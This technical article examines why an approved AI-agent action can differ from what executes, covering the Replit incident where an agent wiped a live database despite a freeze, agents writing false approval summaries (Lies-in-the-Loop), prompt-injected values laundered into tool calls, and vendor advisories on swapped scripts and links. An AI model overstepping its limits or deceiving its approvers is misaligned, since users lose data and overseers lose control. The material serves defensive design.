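# Why an approved agent action can differ from the action that executes

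## The path from approval to side effect

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. The model reads a request, picks a tool, such as a database query or a payment call, and fills in the arguments. Some actions only fetch information. Others have side effects, which are lasting changes outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent message or a changed record. Because side effects can be hard to undo, operators often require authorisation first. An authorisation is a decision by a person or a policy system that a particular action, or a class of actions, may go ahead. An approval is an authorisation that a person gives for an action shown to them.

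Approval and the side effect usually happen at different times and in different places. A supervisor approves an action on a screen, and the effect happens at the sink, the component that produces it, such as a database, a payment service or a command runner. The commit is the last point at which the system could still withhold the effect. The execution gap is the time between authorisation and commit, together with any difference between what somebody authorised and what the system commits.

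An executed action can differ from the approved one even when nothing changes between approval and execution. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, which are vendors' notices of defects they have since repaired, from the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In every case an approval existed and the product did something the approval did not permit. In five cases something had changed while the approval stood, such as when someone had rewritten an approved script or the operator had tightened the policy. In the other twelve nothing had changed, and the product went beyond what the approval named or displayed. The collection establishes that this happens in products people use, but not how often, because 13 of the 17 advisories come from OpenClaw and all of them cover defects that somebody found and reported.

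### One refund, followed to the end

Suppose a company runs customer-service agents for many client businesses, called tenants, on shared software. A customer of tenant T-17 complains about a faulty lamp, and the agent asks to refund $40 on order 8123. A supervisor approves the refund at 10:00, and the payment service executes it at 10:20. The refund passes through six stages: proposal, authorisation, issue of a proof, queueing, dispatch and commit. No single component holds all the relevant facts at any stage.

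At the proposal stage, the agent turns a conversation into a structured request with an operation, a tenant, an order and an amount. It has the conversation and a copy of the order record from the time it read the record, but no authority yet. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, lecture slides on agent authorisation, advises developers to include the targets, values, timing and preconditions in the request. Preconditions are facts that must be true for the action to make sense. For the refund, one precondition is that nobody has already refunded order 8123.

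Authorisation comes next. It involves several easily confused questions, and the UT Austin slides separate four: whether the software can interpret the fields, whether the named objects exist, whether this actor may request this effect, and whether a human accepted this exact effect. A well-formed refund on a real order, from an agent with refund rights, meets the first three conditions, but the fourth is unsettled until the supervisor clicks. She sees whatever the approval screen displays at 10:00. The approval service has her identity, the time and, if its developers built it to keep one, a copy of what she saw.

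The approval service then issues a proof of authorisation, which is the token, signature or record that a later component accepts as evidence of the decision. Afterwards, anyone checking the proof can verify only what it contains. If it reads only "approved by the supervisor", it shows that she approved something, but not what. Including a digest of the request, a short fingerprint computed from the data that changes if the data change, ties the proof to one refund. This is called binding, and it makes the proof invalid for any other action. The UT Austin proof contains the digest, the approver, the time of issue, a random value that the sink accepts only once, and an expiry 15 minutes after issue. The refund in the example would fail under the expiry rule because its proof would lapse at 10:15.

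The request then waits in a queue, behind other work or a rate limit. The queue stores the request, its order of arrival, and perhaps the proof of approval. If the supervisor changes her mind, the queue does not receive that update unless someone has connected it to the approval service.

At dispatch, a worker process takes the request off the queue, chooses a service's network address, attaches credentials and sends the call. The credentials may permit far more than this one refund. The worker's checks at this point vary widely between products. Santos-Grueiro examined LangChain and OpenHands, two widely used toolkits for building agents. LangChain's approval component (version 1.4.4) matches approvals to pending calls by their position in a list, and the OpenHands toolkit (version 1.47.0) runs every pending action once the user has confirmed. Neither rechecks the approval policy or the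 state of the outside world when the tool runs. OpenAI's agent toolkit (version 0.23.1) does look up a decision at execution time, tied to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments.

The payment service commits the payment. At 10:20 it has the current balance, the current order record and the request as it arrived. It has never had access to the approval screen, and whether the approval still stands is recorded elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro describes this as a problem of ownership: an approval service grants permission, a resource service tracks versions, and an orchestrator (the program that coordinates the workers) records whether a given branch of work may proceed. Each can supply a current fact that does not fully justify the payment. Several recent designs therefore check authority again when the action takes effect.

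After an action runs, someone may need to reconstruct what happened. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) calls for a single record that links the proof, the approval, the identity under which the action ran, the change and the outcome. It treats missing evidence as a failure of authorisation, whereas most operators would treat it as incomplete logging. The agent's own account is not an adequate substitute for this record. The UT Austin slides recommend a receipt that an auditor can compare with the state of the world.

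The refund can go wrong in five ways between 10:00 and 10:20 even though the supervisor's decision was genuine and sensible.

| Failure | What the supervisor approved | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Changed parameters | $40 on order 8123 | Pays $400 on order 8123 |
| Replay (presenting a genuine proof again after it has served its purpose) | One refund of $40 | Accepts the same proof twice and pays $80 |
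| Wrong endpoint | A refund through the payment service | The store-credit service accepts the proof and issues $40 of credit |
| Wrong tenant | A refund from T-17's account | Takes $40 from tenant T-18, which also has an order 8123 |
| Stale authorisation (valid when given, but since revoked, expired or overtaken by events) | A refund she stood behind at 10:00 | Pays at 10:20 although she withdrew the approval at 10:12 |

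### The wider gap between intention and execution

The table leaves out cases where a supervisor approves the wrong refund. Suppose the customer was owed $14, the agent proposed $40, and the supervisor approved it without reading. The payment matches the approval, so there is no execution gap, even though the result is not what the supervisor wanted.

In a position paper, *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the "authorization-execution gap" as the divergence between what a person intends to authorise and what the agent finally executes. They divide the path from intention to outcome into five transitions: the person puts the intention into words, the agent interprets the words, the agent acts, it may hand work to another agent, and the run ends. A gap can open at the first transition, before any tool has run. In their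 example, Alice tells a travel agent program to book an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. She has not said whether $250 means the listed fare or the final charge, or what the program should do if no such flight exists.

The execution gap in the narrower sense begins only once a decision is on record. It overlaps heavily with the gap between intention and outcome, but neither contains the other. If the supervisor meant to refund $400, approved $40 by mistake, and the service then paid $400, the outcome would match her intention, but the system would still have executed something she never authorised.

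The two problems are worth keeping apart because the narrower one is much easier to solve. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the agent cannot directly observe what a person intends and has only the instructions to go on. A payment service can compare a request with a record of approval field by field, without inferring what the supervisor had in mind. But even a perfect solution to this narrower problem would not resolve the ambiguity in Alice's budget.

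### Identity, permission and possession

Authentication establishes who is making a call, while authorisation determines whether the call may go ahead. At 10:20 the payment service may authenticate the worker and still have no information about whether anyone approved this refund.

Most companies manage permissions through identity and access management systems, which assign roles to people and programs. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) notes that these systems govern who may act but do not settle whether a specific action should run. Fatmi has an interest in this point because his company makes a product to address the gap, but the point holds for any role that covers refunds in general. His stronger claim, that the frameworks which coordinate agents are structurally unable to refuse an action at execution time, is harder to accept because the lookup in OpenAI's toolkit appears to do so, at least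 for the tools it covers.

Broad roles also let an agent bypass the approval step. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in cloud systems, where an agent or its wrapper program holds a fixed role with generic permissions, which lets the agent call the service directly. The paper proposes that agents and their wrappers should hold no standing credentials for making changes.

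In July 2025, according to the UT Austin slides, an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive change against a live database and erased records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The user had repeatedly told it to freeze all changes, but the freeze existed only in the conversation. The agent's standing credential still allowed it to change the database, and no human saw the exact change before it ran. The access-control system did not fail, because nobody had given it an approval to enforce.

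Many proofs and credentials are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them, without checking that the presenter is the party they were issued to. This suits a system with queues and workers, because the token can travel with the request. However, any copy works as well as the original, including a copy in a log file or in a message that a worker sends twice. An issuer can limit a token by adding an expiry, a list of permitted operations or an audience, which is the only service that should accept it. These limits work only if the receiving service checks them. Even then, a token that permits "refunds" authorises a class of actions, although the supervisor approved only one.

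### Two older problems

Both halves of the execution gap have precedents in operating-system security. The first is the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTTOU) error. In *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues trace its description to McPhee in 1974. In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996), Bishop and Dilger gave a definition that still applies: a program checks some characteristic of an object, then takes an action that assumes the characteristic still holds when it does not.

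The standard case comes from Unix. A program with high privileges checks whether the user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the name can come to point to a different file, which the program has not checked. Bishop and Dilger note that such a flaw can be exploited only if the program leaves an interval between check and use, and someone untrusted can change what the check established during that interval.

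The refund meets the first condition with 20 minutes to spare. Whether it meets the second depends on who can write to the queue, the order record or the policy. Damage does not require an attacker, because a colleague who amends the order at 10:08 for good reasons also removes the basis for the supervisor's decision. Santos-Grueiro therefore includes innocent concurrent changes among the things a sink must guard against.

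The classical fix is to make the check and the use a single atomic step, so that nothing can change between them. Tsafrir and colleagues explain that programmers found this so hard because the Unix file interface offered no general way to join the two operations, and that even experts who set out to fix a known case got it wrong. The window lasted only milliseconds, which was some reassurance until 2005, when Borisov and colleagues showed that an attacker could slow the checking program down and win the race almost every time. In an agent system that waits for human approval, the wait itself lengthens the window, so an attacker doesn't need to slow anything down.

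Time-of-check to time-of-use explains at most five of the 17 advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected, the ones in which something had changed. The vendors filed four advisories under that heading, all from this group. The second old problem partly explains the other twelve.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates users' code, had permission to write in its own directory to keep usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

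In this case, the check ran against the wrong authority, although nothing changed between check and use. The compiler had two authorities, its own and that of the user who ran it, and Hardy attributes the fault to its having no way to indicate which one it was using at a given moment. He first describes an attempted repair, a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, and reports that some applications soon needed more than two. He preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for their own file, but cannot give it one for the billing file because they don't have one.

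A payment worker that serves every tenant is in the same position as the compiler. Its credentials give it access to every account, so an ordinary permission check passes even if a request from tenant T-17 contains tenant T-18's account number. A proof that names the tenant, the order and the amount works partly like Hardy's capability, because it combines the permission with the object it applies to.

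### How agents widen the gap

Conventional payment software also has queues and privileged workers, but agents lengthen the time between approval and execution and increase the number of components that handle each request.

Requiring approval adds a wait before the action runs. Fatmi observes that agents propose actions faster than people can review them, so requests pile up. In a stress test of his software, 500 threads waited on a single deferred action, and the decision reached all of them within milliseconds of the approval. In his system, the waiting requests share one decision record and the action may run only once. Without such a rule, each of the 500 requests could try to use the same approval.

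In a long run, an agent may read an approval early, spend an hour on other steps and act on it at the end. Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and, in his reading, one defect recurs in them under different names: software checks authorisation once and then trusts it indefinitely. He sees it in permissions that outlive the subtask they were for, in files that change after the agent has read them, and in tools reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents find and call external tools. With MCP, the agent's software may examine a tool's description once and rely on it in every later call. *Mind the Gap*, one of the surveyed studies, measured part of the problem on a benchmark of 66 tasks. Three countermeasures combined (rewriting the prompt, monitoring state and fusing tools so that check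 and use run together) lowered the rate of time-of-check flaws from 12% to 8%.

If the payment service pays but its reply is lost, the worker registers a timeout, which looks the same as a payment that never happened, and retries the request. Fatmi lists retries and fallbacks among the ways agent systems continue by default after a failure. A fallback may also send the request to a different destination from the first attempt.

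When one agent delegates work to another, the action that executes can differ from the one approved. Wu and colleagues argue that permission does not automatically transfer with the work; the second agent receives some text and state and decides for itself what it may do. In Alice's case, a planning agent keeps to the morning departure, and a ranking agent keeps to economy class and picks a ticket listed at $235. A booking service then adds $28 in taxes and seat fees, checks only that the seat exists and the payment clears, and charges $263. Each step looks acceptable under the part of the instruction that the agent or service had.

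The last addition has no close parallel in older payment software. An agent assembles its tool calls from text, some of which other people can write. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, only a sequence of text to continue. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could in principle be repaired, but David C doubts that language models can ever be fully repaired, and he advises designers to assume that anyone who can write into the model's input can reach the tools behind it. He also passes on a rule of thumb from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. By this rule,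 an agent that has just read a customer's email may request a refund but not grant one, which is a good argument for having the supervisor. But the order number and the amount may both have come from that email, and she can judge them only if the approval screen shows them as the payment service will receive them.

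## Parameters that change after approval or were never shown

The payment that executes can differ from the $40 refund the supervisor approved in two ways. First, the request may change after she clicks, because a worker rewrites the amount during a retry or the agent rebuilds the call from its conversation and gets a figure wrong. Second, the request may stay the same, but the supervisor saw only part of it or the approval service recorded only part of it. Suppose her screen shows the order and the amount but has no room for a field that sends the money to a gift card. She approves, the money goes to the gift card, and a comparison of the request before and after approval finds no difference.

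The standard remedy, a digest, works well for requests altered after approval, but it works for requests shown or recorded only in part only if someone first makes the display and the record complete.

### Binding the approval to one refund

The approval service begins by putting the request in canonical form, an agreed way of writing it so that the same request always produces the same bytes. Programs often exchange requests as JSON, a text format made of named fields, and JSON lets a program write the fields in any order and with any spacing. RFC 8785, a specification that Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman published in 2020, removes these choices. It drops the spacing, sorts the fields by name and fixes one way of writing each number. The refund then reads:

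`{"amount_cents":4000,"currency":"USD","operation":"refund","order":"8123","pay_to":"original card","tenant":"T-17"}`

A hash function H turns these bytes into a digest. If C(r) is the canonical form of the request r, the approval service stores d = H(C(r)) with the approval. At 10:20 the payment service receives a request r′, which should match r, and computes H(C(r′)) itself. It pays only if the result equals d. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different byte strings with the same digest under a modern hash function such as SHA-256, so changing the amount from 4000 to 40000 cents produces a mismatch.

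The payment service has to compute the digest from the values it is about to use. A digest supplied by the worker shows only which values the worker had when it calculated the digest. The stored digest d also needs protection, because anyone who can change both d and the amount can make them match again. The approval service therefore signs d or keeps it in a record that the worker cannot write to.

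### How the comparison goes wrong

Some errors make the payment service refuse a refund that the supervisor approved. RFC 8785 writes the JSON numbers 40 and 40.00 both as 40, so their digests match, but it keeps the characters of a string unchanged, so "40" and "40.00" give different digests. Nobody loses money when a refund is refused this way, but a developer who sees it happen often may be tempted to loosen the comparison.

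It is worse when the digests match but the payment is wrong. Suppose the request gives the amount as 4000, with no unit. The approval screen treats it as cents and displays $40.00, while the payment service treats it as dollars and pays $4,000. The digests match because both components hashed the same bytes. Canonical form specifies how a program writes a value but not what the value means, so the request has to include the unit and currency, and both components have to interpret them the same way.

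Two different long order numbers can also produce the same digest, because RFC 8785 treats JSON numbers as double-precision values, which cannot represent every whole number above 2^53 (about nine quadrillion). Developers avoid this by writing identifiers as text, as the example does with order 8123.

The comparison can also miss default values. If the request omits the refund's destination, the payment service may fill in the tenant's usual setting, store credit. The digest still matches because the field was missing from both the approved request and the one the service received. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* includes refunds in its examples and lists default values as one of several reasons an approved call can have different effects. It proposes a wrapper, EffectGuard, that tries out a risky action before committing it, so that the approval covers its effect. A simpler precaution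 for the refund is to fill in every default before the supervisor sees the request and have the payment service reject any request with missing fields.

Developers deliberately leave some fields out of a digest, such as a retry counter that changes with each attempt. But any omitted field can change without detection, so if they omit the tenant, a proof for T-17 also fits T-18. The UT Austin slides give an example of a fuller request, in which an agent asks to publish a make-up quiz. The request names the course, the quiz, the student, and the opening and closing times with their time zone, and it requires that the quiz be unpublished and have no attempts. It includes the questions only as a digest, which keeps it short, but a person cannot read a digest, so the approval screen also has to show the questions.

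### A precedent in payments

European payment law has required a similar link since September 2019. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, when a customer starts an electronic payment remotely, the bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates the code. Payment specialists call this dynamic linking. The regulation also requires the bank to protect the information on the customer's screen, so it covers what the customer sees as well as what the bank executes.

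When the final amount isn't known yet, as when a hotel blocks a sum on a card, the regulation ties the code to the sum the payer agreed to have blocked. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the named payees. Dynamic linking would have stopped the booking service from using a code for $235 to charge $263 for Alice's flight.

A refund service that bound approval only to the amount and payee would catch the change from $40 to $400, but it would accept a $40 refund to the same customer for the wrong order. Many agent actions have neither an amount nor a payee, and developers have to decide which fields matter for those.

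### What vendors had to repair

The 17 advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected are cases where developers decided this too narrowly. He fixed the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each had to name a repaired version, an approval or standing permission, and a lasting effect outside the scope of that approval or permission. He excluded forged approvals, actions that ran without any approval, and errors in how a product parsed a command. He also left out four advisories he considered open to dispute. When a language-model agent repeated the selection from the rules and sources, it agreed with him on 18 of 21 decisions, so the exact total depends somewhat on judgement.

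In two of the twelve cases where nothing had changed since the approval, approved work went to the wrong machine. The table lists the other ten. In the table, "arguments" are the options and values that follow a program's name in a command.

| Product and repaired version | What the approval covered | What the product executed | What the fix checks or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor 1.3 | A command in a dialog | The command with arguments the dialog hid | The installation dialog shows the arguments |
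| OpenClaw 2026.2.24 | The command on the screen | The command with arguments the screen left out | The approval text shows every argument |
| OpenClaw 2026.2.14 | A command on the list of permitted commands | Different arguments | The executed arguments match the command the product evaluated |
| OpenClaw 2026.2.25 | The command on the screen | Another program | The approval matches the exact program and arguments |
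| OpenClaw 2026.2.26 | A request | The request with different environment settings | The approval covers the arguments, the folder and a digest of the environment |
| OpenClaw 2026.2.22 | A command run through another program | A different inner command | The stored permission keeps the inner program |
| OpenClaw 2026.8.1 | One exact command | The same program with other arguments | An "Allow Always" permission keeps the arguments |
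| OpenClaw 2026.8.1 | A command in one folder | The command in another folder | A reusable approval is valid only in its folder |
| Claude Code 2.1.179 | A plugin at one exact version | The latest code on a branch with the same name | The downloaded version matches the approved digest |
| Claude Code 2.1.84 | A folder the user trusts | Scripts from another folder | The product verifies the link between the folders |

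Checking a digest at execution would not have been enough in the first two cases, because the full command could have matched its digest and the user would still have approved arguments that the screen did not show. The vendors fixed the display instead.

The record behind "Allow Always" had a similar weakness. The user saw one exact command, but OpenClaw stored a broader permission that left out the arguments. In the refund example, the supervisor would tick "always allow" beside $40 on order 8123, and the system would record only "refunds". Of the twelve fixes for cases without an intervening change, six expand what the product shows or stores, including the fix for one of the wrong-machine cases. The other six compare the action with the approval more strictly. This suggests that a team adding a digest should first check which details it covers.

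Too many of the cases come from OpenClaw for the sample to support a comparison between products. Several of them concern related parts of its approval system. In late February 2026, OpenClaw began matching approvals to the exact command it ran, but its "Allow Always" permissions did not keep the command's arguments until version 2026.8.1. The repeated repairs suggest that a product with several ways of granting permission needs the same check in each one.

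### How agent toolkits match approvals to calls

Before a payment service can check anything, the agent's software must match the supervisor's decision to the right pending call. The three toolkits that Santos-Grueiro examined do this differently.

According to LangChain's *Human in the loop*, LangChain by default collects waiting calls in one batch, and the decisions must come back in the same order as the calls. Suppose the agent requests a $40 refund and the closure of an account, and the supervisor approves the refund and rejects the closure. If the approval screen sorts the calls differently and returns the decisions in that order, the account closes and the customer gets no refund. LangChain also offers a mode that pauses once for each call, which should make this mix-up less likely.

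A reviewer in LangChain can also edit a call's arguments and tool name before it runs, according to *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the reference page for the JavaScript version. The executed call then legitimately differs from the agent's proposal, so a digest has to cover the edited call. LangChain advises reviewers to edit conservatively because a large change may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool more than once.

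The single confirmation in OpenHands can work only if the screen shows every pending action in full. If the supervisor reads the refund and overlooks the account closure underneath, her click approves both.

OpenAI's toolkit fingerprints a call's arguments, so a call with a different amount should not match an existing approval. The sample program in OpenAI's *Human in the loop* shows the reviewer the tool's name and arguments, and saves the paused run to disk until the decision arrives. A developer who copies this pattern also needs to protect the saved file. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the guide to the JavaScript version, extends the same approval process to agents that work for other agents. The developer can require one approval for handing over the work and another for a tool that the second agent uses.

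The fingerprint gives the strongest match of the three, but it covers only the path up to the tool call. A queue or worker could still change the amount after the call, when OpenAI's toolkit has already finished its check. Santos-Grueiro also notes that the documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does not specify what a one-time approval covers, so users cannot tell from it which changes would require a new approval.

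### Showing the approver the real action

Digests and fingerprints do not help if the supervisor relies on a false description. Many coding agents write the summary that appears in the approval dialog. In 2025, researchers at the security company Checkmarx showed that an attacker who controls the agent can forge this summary, an attack they called Lies-in-the-Loop. The user reads a harmless sentence and approves, and the agent runs something else.

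Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes a property called Consent Integrity to prevent this. It has four conditions:

1. A trusted program outside the agent produces the description from the actual action.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as network connections and deletions.
3. The agent can neither draw over the dialog nor answer it.
4. No other action can run under the approval.

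Weng's prototype meets the last condition with a digest of the action in canonical form. The second condition is the hardest to meet, at least for coding agents. A bank can show an amount and a payee, but a shell command may contain encoded text or call a script whose contents do not appear in the command. Weng accepts that no program can interpret every command and settles for a weaker guarantee. If the analyser cannot classify something, the dialog must mark it as uninspectable and never present it as safe.

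In tests on 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, the prototype named a specific danger in 405, marked 792 as uninspectable, and let the remaining 10.0% pass without a prompt. On 28,798 examples of normal use from another public catalogue, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable. Both results come largely from one list of trusted programs. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but would let more misuse through.

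GTFOBins is a better test than Weng's own small collection of attacks, on which the prototype missed nothing. But it is no longer a completely fresh test, because Weng reports that improvements to the analyser reduced silent passes on the same catalogue from 15.0% to 10.0%. The prototype also refused all three attempts to swap the action after approval. This confirms that the comparison works, but it assumes that the dialog is protected and that every action passes through the checking program, which the prototype does not enforce.

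*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that operates a web browser. Its approval card appears outside the agent's channel and defaults to refusal, and the browser checks that the action it executes is the one on the card. In a benchmark of 24 scenarios, including legitimate tasks, attack success rates fell from 80–100% to zero on all five models. A program stood in for the person who confirms, so the result does not measure how often real people would read the card.

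In screening for a user study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only 3 of 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, while 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The sample is small, but a system that marks 87% of normal commands as uninspectable would give these users many more prompts to dismiss. A refund has far fewer fields than a shell command, so a payment screen can show the whole action without overwhelming the supervisor.

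### Asking who chose each value

A supervisor can approve a request based on false information even when the screen is accurate and the digest matches. Suppose the customer's email claims that a manager has already approved a $400 refund, and the agent copies the amount and the claimed approval into its request. If the supervisor approves the request without checking the order, every later comparison still succeeds.

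In another paper, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), Santos-Grueiro calls this problem "authority laundering", where text that should serve only as evidence determines what a tool does. His system, CXI, checks which sources influenced each field of a request. A field passes only if all of those sources had permission to influence it and at least one source authorises the exact value.

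In the refund, the email may legitimately supply the order number. A trusted validator could check that order 8123 exists and belongs to this customer, then release the number for use only in the order field. The same email could not fill in the approval status, even if it contained the word "approved". CXI tracks influence as well as copying. If the email caused the agent to choose the refund tool, CXI treats that choice as coming from the email, even though the tool's name comes from a trusted list.

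The tests in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* show that checking the form of a request is not enough. Across 192 cases, a check that only required requests to be well formed let the unauthorised action run every time. CXI blocked all of these actions and still allowed the legitimate ones. In a smaller comparison, CXI stopped all 20 attacks, while a simplified check on the origin of each argument stopped 12. Santos-Grueiro built that simplified check as an approximation, so the comparison does not test CXI against a rival product.

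Instructions to the model gave less consistent protection. In one adversarial test, openly available models proposed unauthorised values in 196 of 300 cases, and a prompt explaining the policy reduced this to 67. With commercial models, a similar prompt reduced such proposals from 85 of 400 cases to none.

CXI has to go beyond fields when a value is itself a set of instructions, such as a command or a database query. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) demonstrates this problem using Claude Code. The user approves one exact command that saves changes to a project's history, but the project already contains a script that adds every changed file before each save. In 9 of 20 runs, the command's text matched what the user had approved, but the command also saved an edit that the approval did not cover.

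Wang then tested a token that covered seven facts, including the user, the session, the tool and its arguments. It stopped a different agent or session from using an approval, but changed the outcome in only one of the 20 runs with the saving script, because all seven facts stayed the same. Wang built the project for the experiment and tested a single product, and the paper is a working draft, so the 45% is not an estimate for ordinary projects. The limitation still applies to any proof that covers only the text of a call.

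For such actions, CXI ties the authorisation to the effect the sink will produce. For a code change, the effect is the exact change to the stored files. For a database query, it includes the query as the database interprets it, the role it runs under and the data it may write. In 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised effect got through, and the agent completed 231 tasks. Of the 169 failures, 73 came from output the software could not parse, 61 from effects that had no authorisation, and 35 from authorised actions that ran but did not solve the task.

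These results are evidence that CXI enforces its policy, but people still have to write that policy correctly. The policies in the evaluation cover 24 sinks with 149 fields, of which 85 need protection. The first audit found 18 faults, nine of them severe. Some policies did not account for text that could change what the sink does, and some accepted approvals written in ordinary language.

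## Unchanged calls that point to changed things

The digest of the $40 refund covers six fields, and at least two of them refer to data stored elsewhere. "8123" identifies an order record in a database, and "original card" means whichever card that record lists when the payment service looks it up. If a colleague edits the card on the order at 10:08, the request's bytes stay the same and its digest still matches, but the money goes to a card the supervisor never saw.

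A field of this kind is an indirect reference, a label that some program later resolves, which means exchanging it for the thing it stands for. File paths, script names, branches of a code project, positions on a web page and entries in a list of tools all work this way. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, a study of agents that operate web browsers, define the resulting error in symbols. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. If s_c is the state at the check and s_u the state at the use, the error occurs when

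Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The same a appears on both sides, so a digest of a cannot reveal the difference.

Santos-Grueiro separates the contents of a request from the assumptions about the outside world behind the decision. A sink can compare the request's target and arguments with the approved version. He calls the assumptions premises, such as what a file contains or where a path leads, and the sink has to check them against the outside world. The policy writer has to think of each premise and declare it. Three of the fixes for the 17 advisories he collected check a premise of this kind, and all three repaired references in OpenClaw.

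### Four references that changed after approval

The earliest of the four cases on record concerns Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A project opened in Cursor can contain a configuration file that lists MCP tools, and each entry gives the command that starts a tool. The user approved an entry once, and according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the public record of the flaw, versions up to 1.2.4 did not ask again if someone later edited the command. Anyone who could write to the shared project could make that edit. According to Check Point's *CVE-2025-54136*, from the security company that found the flaw, the edited command ran every time the user opened the project, so a single approval kept producing new effects. Cursor 1.3 asks for a new approval when the entry changes. It also fixes the installation dialog, which had hidden a command's arguments and could have caused a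 user to miss the edit when asked to approve again.

In OpenClaw, a user could approve the command `sh ./script.sh`, which runs whatever the file script.sh contains. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) explains that the file could change between approval and execution while the approved command stayed the same. The developers made a first fix on 7 March 2026 and completed it two days later. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27022* (2026) describes the completed fix, in version 2026.3.8. For scripts run through Bun and Deno, two programs that execute JavaScript, OpenClaw takes a snapshot of the file at approval and refuses to run the script if it no longer matches.

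The repair still had gaps, because OpenClaw had to recognise which part of a command was a script. On 13 March, GitLab's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026) reported that the check missed scripts started by some other programs, including tsx and jiti. A user could approve a harmless script started by one of these, and OpenClaw would still run it if it was rewritten after approval. A product that pins the files it recognises and lets the rest through will have this problem with every new way of running a script.

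OpenClaw's search path caused a similar mismatch one step earlier, when the program was chosen. A command usually begins with a short program name such as `tr`, and the operating system runs the first match it finds in a list of folders called the search path. If the search path changes after approval, the same name can start a different program. GCVE's *GHSA-Q399-23R3-HFX4* (2026) records that OpenClaw fixed this by resolving the name when it prepares the approval, storing the program's full location in a plan that cannot be altered, and requiring the same program at execution.

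That fix, released in version 2026.3.1, introduced a new defect. While preparing commands for approval, the new code rewrote some that ran inside another program, which changed what they did. GitLab's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026) explains that a user could approve a command that only printed the word "SAFE", and OpenClaw could run a local script instead. Resolving names early is sound, provided the user sees the resolved command and the product runs exactly that command.

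The last of the four involved a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another file or folder. The user approved a command to run in a working folder whose name was a symbolic link. Someone then pointed the link to a different folder, and the command ran there. According to Santos-Grueiro, OpenClaw has checked since version 2026.2.25 that the working folder is not a symbolic link. This check is simpler than recording where the link led at approval, but it also rejects projects that use symbolic links for ordinary reasons.

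Cursor's flaw involved MCP and OpenClaw's involved files. Researchers tend to study the two separately, although Rashidi finds the same defect in both. Of the 39 papers he surveyed, he classifies two under time-of-check errors and four under MCP threats.

### Tasks that check first and act later

Agents make some of the checks themselves. An agent may read a calendar, find that Tuesday at 3 is free, and book it in a later call, after somebody else has taken it. The booking request is exactly what the agent intended, but Tuesday at 3 is no longer free.

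In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) presented the first study of this error in agents built on language models. They started from AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office software. They removed tasks about planted instructions, which are a different problem, and tasks with a single tool call, which have no interval between check and use. They then read the correct sequence of calls for each of the remaining 66 tasks and judged 56 to be vulnerable, because an early call reads something that must stay unchanged for a later call to be correct.

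Lilienthal and Hong then tried a countermeasure at each of three stages. Before the agent planned, a language model rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act much later. This lowered the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53 and made no safe plan vulnerable. They suspect that the tasks were worded too explicitly to leave the agent much choice of tools.

A monitor looked for risky pairs of calls while the agent planned, and halted the agent before it completed one. GPT-4o had labelled every ordered pair of tools in advance, using only the tools' descriptions. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those the agent planned. It missed most cases because a tool's description does not show whether a given task depends on the earlier reading.

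They also combined risky pairs of calls into single tools, so the software performs the check and the action together without returning to the model in between. In the Slack environment, this shortened the average gap between check and action from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

With all three countermeasures, the share of executed runs containing the error fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. These percentages are hard to interpret because hand labeling had identified the error in 55 of 66 plans, or 83%. The monitor detected 14% of those 55, or about eight, which is 12% of 66, so the 12% may count only the errors that the monitor could detect. If so, the countermeasures removed about three of the eight detected cases, and the monitor missed most of the vulnerable plans.

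The shorter gap is the more useful result. Lilienthal and Hong call the fused tools atomic, but another user can still take the calendar slot in the 0.08 seconds that remain. Fusing suits only checks that ordinary code can make. A fused tool can book an hour if it is free, but it cannot judge from a customer's complaint whether a refund is fair, because fusing removes the step where that judgement would happen.

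### Pages that move before the click

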